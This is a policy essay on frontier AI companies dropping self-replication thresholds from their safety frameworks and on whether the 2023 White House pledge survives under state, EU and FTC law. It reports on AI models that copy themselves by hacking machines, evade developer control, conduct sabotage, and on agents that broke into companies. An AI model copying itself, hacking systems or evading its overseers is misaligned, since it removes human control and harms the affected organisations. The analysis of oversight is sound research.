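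Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that it covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". The company now addressed this risk mainly through its thresholds for AI research. They argued that a model good enough to speed up research could be misused or might act without direction, and that companies were likely to use it in their own development work. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews beyond public launches to include large internal deployments of such models. The announcement does not mention the old autonomy level or explain its removal.

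The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It no longer has a separate area for autonomy. It has three areas of misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and a fourth area that combines AI research with misalignment. The fourth includes a new, lower kind of threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", broadly a model's ability to avoid detection and understand its own circumstances.

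*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, welcomes the lower thresholds and stronger security but finds that the framework relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside. For example, Google DeepMind allows itself to assess the research thresholds partly from its own progress in speeding up research, because it considers it unlikely that any outside group will put more effort into this than it does. This is probably true, and it means much of the relevant evidence will be inside Google.

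### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

None of these three had published a replication test by the end of 2024. Microsoft and Amazon both issued safety frameworks in 2025. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists both frameworks, along with those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among the policies that address risks from AI systems that improve AI without human help. This suggests that Microsoft and Amazon joined the discussion as the leading companies were turning to automated research. It does not show that either company set a threshold for replication, which is a different ability.

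Meta is missing from that list, but the list may only give examples, so this is weak evidence that Meta's framework left out autonomous AI improvement. The omission is consistent with what Meta's spokesperson said in July 2024 about not testing specifically for self-replication. OpenAI still credits Meta's framework with informing the five criteria that replication failed to meet in April 2025.

The main changes at the three companies that had set a replication threshold were as follows.

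| Date | Company and version | Treatment of replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | 50% success on replication tasks triggers stronger safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI beta | Surviving and replicating "in the wild" is one route to the critical level |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Running and sustaining copies on rented hardware is the one autonomy level |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | An example of an ability to consider after a checkpoint for software tasks |
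| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Attention moves to misuse and deceptive alignment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | A research category with no threshold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No separate threshold; sabotage and automated research instead |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | No separate area; stealth and automated research instead |

### What the companies now promise to report

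A framework affects which results reach the public, because companies tend to organise their system cards around the thresholds they have set. When OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, its framework still tracked autonomy as a category. The outside red-teamers had concentrated on other subjects, but OpenAI's own tests covered replication. One task gave GPT-4o access to a Microsoft cloud account and required it to load an open-source language model there and make it available to other programs. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o completed some of the steps but scored 0% on its replication tasks across 100 trials.

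This is stronger evidence that OpenAI kept its promise after July 2023 than Wang and colleagues' brief verdict on the later o1 card. The result is also useful because the number of trials is known and the remark about partial success shows that there was some progress despite the zero.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations for each *tracked* category with each major deployment. It can still test for replication and report the result, but leaving replication out of a system card no longer departs from its own policy, even if it falls short of the White House pledge.

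Anthropic has moved towards longer reports that appear less often. Since February 2026 it has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The reports are to describe what the models can do, how they tend to behave, how Anthropic monitors them and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It must also obtain an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold *and* the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important.

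This goes well beyond the July 2023 text by covering internal use and addressing inclination. But the reader gets a long argument in which the company weighs many kinds of evidence, and such arguments are harder to compare across companies than scores would be.

### Weaker promises to stop

The first frameworks attached consequences to replication, but the companies have since loosened many of their promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 on a Future of Life Institute assessment in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers said all four were "moving the goalposts" by weakening or eliminating earlier commitments to pause development if their systems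 approached dangerous thresholds.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its worries, as Axios noted. The grades are also based largely on what companies publish, and only five of the nine answered the institute's survey. But readers can check the charge against the frameworks themselves, which support it to different degrees.

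In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build larger models outran its safety measures. In its 2026 policy, the company separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

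The argument has some merit, since one company's pause would not stop a rival from releasing a dangerous model. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. Outsiders would also find it hard to hold a company to a pledge to stop only when it is ahead, or when everyone else is being careful, because the pledge depends on the company's judgment of its competitors.

OpenAI's 2025 framework still requires a halt to development if a model reaches the critical level in a tracked category before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI may now lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. In 2023, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild would have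 been rated critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk or stop developing it. Since April 2025, that ability alone has not required a halt.

Google DeepMind's first promise was already loose. If a model reached a warning level before the precautions were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols". Its 2026 framework lets the company consider what other public models can do when judging whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If it applied the same reasoning to replication, a threshold would be almost meaningless, because anyone can already get open models that can copy themselves.

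### Neglect or a better measure?

The best argument for the change is that replication may be the wrong danger to test for. A model working inside an AI company has less need to earn money, rent servers and spread, because it already has computers, permission to run experiments and access to the code that will train its successor. Sabotage would probably be an easier way for such a model to cause harm than escape, and a replication test would not reveal sabotage.

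The new measures also cover parts of the problem that replication tests handle badly. Stealth tests give some evidence of whether a copy could survive once somebody starts looking for it, which researchers have hardly studied. Sabotage reports assess whether a model is inclined to act against its developer. Testing whether a model can copy files to a server measures neither of these, and scores on that test will keep rising as models get better at ordinary computer work.

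The old threshold would also make less practical difference to Anthropic now, because a model that passed the replication tasks would mostly trigger precautions the company has already taken. Reaching the threshold in 2023 would have triggered level 3 safeguards. Anthropic already applies level 3 protections because of the risk of biological and chemical weapons, and has promised to maintain or improve them.

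The weakness in this argument is that a model can copy itself before it can do the work of Anthropic's research staff. A Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters copied itself in Palisade's experiments, and no company would consider a model of that size close to automating AI research. A threshold for automated research therefore gives no warning of replication, which smaller and cheaper models can achieve first.

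Anthropic's checkpoint of two- to eight-hour software tasks had a similar limit. It could reasonably rule out danger while models failed it, but once a model passes, somebody has to run the more specific test. Anthropic had said that when a model passed, it would update its list of thresholds to consider additional risks. The list it adopted in 2026 added sabotage and left out replication.

Companies have good reasons not to halt development just because a model can install itself on a server prepared for it, but those reasons don't apply to publishing the score to keep the public informed. OpenAI needed only a few sentences to report the result for GPT-4o. Automated research and sabotage are probably the more important dangers inside a company, but assessing them depends heavily on private evidence and the company's own judgment. Replication is one of the few related abilities that outsiders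 can measure for themselves on open models, and a regular score from each developer would let them see how far ahead the closed models are.

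## Whether the pledge still applies after the repeal and the new state laws

Wang and colleagues point out that President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 did not undo the companies' promises. Under the July 2023 White House text, the companies "intend" the promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The White House repeated this clause in the September version.

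By December 2026, no federal regulation of that kind existed. California has a law in force that covers some of the same subjects, New York and Illinois have laws that take effect in January 2027, and European Union rules explicitly mention self-replication. The self-replication line probably still applies, although a company that sells its models in Europe could reasonably argue that it does not.

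### What the clause leaves open

The companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations arrive. Davis Wright Tremaine put it more strongly in July 2023, telling clients that the commitments "will remain in effect" until then. A company that changed its mind would be going back on a stated intention, and the text does not require it to tell anyone.

The clause also doesn't specify whose regulations count. In the preamble, the White House promised executive action and bipartisan legislation "at home" and treated work with allies toward an international code of conduct as a separate project, which suggests that the drafters had American federal rules in mind. But state laws are binding rules too, and the clause doesn't exclude them.

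It is also unclear whether the eight pledges end together or one at a time. If they end together, that may never happen, because the eighth pledge is to develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and no safety regulation is likely to require that. It makes more sense to read each pledge as ending separately, so that a law on watermarks would replace only the pledge on watermarks.

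It also makes sense to consider each company separately. A law that applies only to the largest developers imposes no new duty on Stability AI, so it can hardly replace the company's pledge.

Biden's 2023 order required companies to report tests, not to run them, and the Commerce Department's permanent reporting rule never took effect. The order therefore probably did not end the testing pledge, even though it dealt with four of the pledge's five matters.

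### What the companies and the government have said

After the November 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Three gave clear answers, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, Salesforce and IBM sent general statements about working with governments or building AI responsibly. The article includes no reply from the other seven.

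In its reply, IBM criticised "discussions of existential risk that aren't grounded in science or reality". It did not mention self-replication, but many people would apply that description to self-replication testing, and IBM had signed a text that called for such testing.

None of the three companies that gave a clear yes had published a replication test. The three that had (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) gave no direct answer, so the companies' statements are a poor guide to which of them would keep testing.

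A few later signs suggest that companies still regarded the commitments as current. In emails from December 2024 and after, published by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon's press office said it was collecting information for a report on companies' progress. In August 2025, seven months after the revocation, an Anthropic web page still listed the White House commitments among eight sets of promises the company was working to meet. The July 2026 version of the page linked Anthropic's activities to many voluntary promises, including separate White House pledges on sexual abuse imagery, but not to the 2023 safety commitments.

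The Trump administration does not appear to have cancelled or endorsed the commitments. Before the inauguration, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that Trump would not "honor the voluntary commitments in full". Her wording implies that the government had made promises, when only the companies had, but she was surely right that companies would feel less pressure from Washington. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals still expected firms to keep investing in most of the same areas.

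### Federal testing since January 2025

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had included "system autonomy" among the institute's subjects, but Lutnick's announcement directed the centre towards "demonstrable risks" and gave only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

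Under the same announcement, the centre was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lutnick had said a week earlier that the government would check models without regulating them. If federal policy stays that way, no federal rules will replace the commitments, which were meant as a stopgap, and the condition for ending them will never be met at the federal level.

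America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but not self-replication or loss of control. Its most relevant proposal was for research on interpretability and "AI control", the study of how to keep a system in check even if it is working against its operators. That research could eventually help with a model that tries to copy itself, but funding it does not require companies to do anything.

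The main federal measure of 2026 is narrower still. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. It does not mention self-replication, autonomy or loss of control, or even biological weapons, which were half of the earlier "bio, cyber" pair.

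Officials finished the resulting framework in August. It tests models' hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into one of these companies, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Anthropic then confirmed three similar cases of its own.

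Those incidents raised the question of what models do when nobody has told them to attack, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure. The order's section on crime also focuses on attacks directed by people, telling the Attorney General to prioritise cases against those who use AI to break into computers. If a model broke in on its own initiative, it would be unclear whom prosecutors should charge.

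Replication could still be part of the classified tests. Palisade's experiments showed that a hacking task extends naturally to installing a copy of the model on the captured machine. But the public can't check, because the White House decided to keep the framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. As of 10 September, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

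The testing centre has also become less open. It changed its name again after President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Commerce Department, *Super Intelligence*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main contact for testing. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

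The government sometimes acts forcefully on particular models. Forlini writes that it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on their security. This went far beyond any consequence threatened in the 2023 commitments, but it is not a regulation on self-replication, because no company could learn from it what to test.

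### The laws side by side

The binding rules that do exist come from the states and from Europe.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Closest wording | A model "evading the control" of its developer or user | Largely follows California | Loss of control, with self-replication named as a source |
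| What the public sees | The company's safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | Much the same | Summaries at most, since full reports go to the regulator |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

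For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum European fine would be $900 million, 900 times California's maximum for one violation.

### California

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing "catastrophic risk." When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

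The law defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. The model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

1. by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
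3. by evading the control of its developer or user

State legislators made the danger of a model acting on its own a defined category of risk, whereas the July 2023 commitments had mentioned it without explanation. They also covered internal use, which the White House text had left out. A company's framework must address the risk that a model it uses internally evades oversight, and the company must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of such risks.

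A model that secretly copied itself to an outside server would clearly be evading its developer's control. The word "or" also helps cover misuse. If a criminal persuaded a model to copy itself off its developer's machines, the model would have evaded the developer's control while still obeying its user.

The two categories fit open models less well. Meta has no control over a downloaded copy of Llama, so the copy has little to evade. The second category might cover a copy that spread by breaking into other people's computers, as the models in Palisade's experiments did. If the copy rented its servers honestly, neither category would obviously apply.

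The bigger difference is that SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other rules, covers "AI sabotage and loss of control". A company can assess that risk by looking for deception and sabotage, as Anthropic increasingly does, without testing whether a model can copy itself. It could also decide that replication alone would not cause 50 deaths. The 2023 pledge set no minimum level of harm and required companies to give attention to self-replication itself.

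### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was better suited to covering self-replication. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. A model that copied itself without being asked would easily have fit the quoted wording, and the duty to report it would not have depended on anyone having died.

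*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments and regulation news site The Paypers, reported that New York had opened registration for large developers ahead of the January start. The article describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as similar. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, and is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

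An audit would provide the outside check that the commitments lacked. But if the auditor checks a company against its own framework, the auditor could find full compliance even though the framework contains no replication test. This is likely, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all removed their replication thresholds.

Neither law can have replaced the pledge yet, because the clause requires regulations to have "come into force". The argument for replacement will get somewhat stronger from January, because three large states will then have rules on much the same subject.

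Those rules may not last. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without a similar replacement, neither the law nor the pledge would bind a company that had treated the pledge as finished. The clause does not specify whether a lapsed pledge resumes.

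### The European Union

The self-replication line of July 2023 survives almost word for word in a recital to the EU's AI Act, an introductory passage that explains the law but is not binding. The recital lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". This risk comes after weapons, cyber abilities and the effects of tool use, and before bias, in the same order as on the White House list. The G7 code of conduct of October 2023 has nearly the same passage and was probably the link between the White House list and the recital.

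The binding part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. It also lists self-replication among the capabilities that companies should consider when looking for risks.

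The European code also goes further on theft than the White House commitments. It calls for companies to protect against a model taking its own weights, as well as against human thieves, and to report a serious breach of that kind to the regulator within five days.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. Of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, Meta is also the only one known to have skipped specific tests for self-replication in 2024, and the code contains the clearest request for such tests. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it manages the same risks.

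### Have the same issues been covered?

A company could reasonably argue that the pledge no longer applies to it. The clause requires only "substantially" the same issues, so the wording of the new rules need not match. SB 53 covers frontier models that escape control, requires public reports and carries fines. European law explicitly covers self-replication. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, which now exist. On this view, a company that follows the new rules has taken the next step, and it would be unfair to hold it to the old text as well.

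The argument that California's SB 53 has replaced the pledge is weak. The pledge is a stopgap, which should last until a rule at least as demanding on the same point takes over. It calls for "significant" attention to self-replication. A company can comply with SB 53 without giving self-replication any attention, even though the law is stronger than the pledge in most other respects.

The argument that regulation has replaced the pledge is much stronger for Europe. A company that has signed the code must analyse loss of control for its most capable models, and would find it hard to justify leaving out an ability that the code names. That seems close enough to "significant attention". However, the preamble suggests that the drafters were waiting for American rules. The companies also promised in 2023 to disclose their red-teaming procedures to the public, whereas the European code sends the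 full reports to the regulator and asks for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce risk. European rules have therefore replaced at most the promise to test, and the promise to disclose still applies.

For most signatories, the self-replication pledge has not expired, but no one is responsible for deciding whether it still applies. The Biden administration, which received the commitments, has left office, and its successor has shown no interest in them. Each company can therefore decide privately whether it is still bound.

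### A broken promise as deception

Consumer protection law is the one body of law that might force an answer. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. Nobody has to prove that the company meant to deceive.

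If the FTC brought a case over self-replication, Meta would be the obvious candidate, because its spokesperson told Transformer in 2024 that it did not specifically test for this. The commission would have the written pledge and that statement, which is close to an admission. Meta would reply that its cyber tests covered a precursor, that it had acknowledged the gap when asked, and that it had promised only "significant attention".

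Materiality would be harder to prove. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim matters to consumers, but a company can rebut the presumption. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with job applications is unlikely to have compared developers' replication tests, but a bank about to give an AI agent access to its network might well care about them, and the law protects business customers too.

A company's failure to keep a promise it made in 2023 does not prove that the promise was deceptive when made. The company takes a greater legal risk if it claims to be keeping the promise now. OpenAI made such a claim in August 2024, when it described its GPT-4o card as "consistent with" the commitments, although in that case it had run a replication test and published the score. The end clause would also help a defendant, who could argue that reasonable readers would expect the promise to lapse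 once laws like SB 53 existed.

Even a successful FTC case would probably cost the company little at first. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. The FTC also seems unlikely to bring a case, since the AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

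State attorneys general have similar powers, though their politics differ. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court held that a company's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, and so subject to the state's laws against false advertising. A company's statements about how it tests its models are fairly similar.

SB 53 gives California a more direct way to act against false claims. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company falsely claimed today that it had tested a model for self-replication, the attorney general could seek a fine without showing that any consumer relied on the claim. A company that stopped mentioning self-replication would face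 much less risk of a fine.
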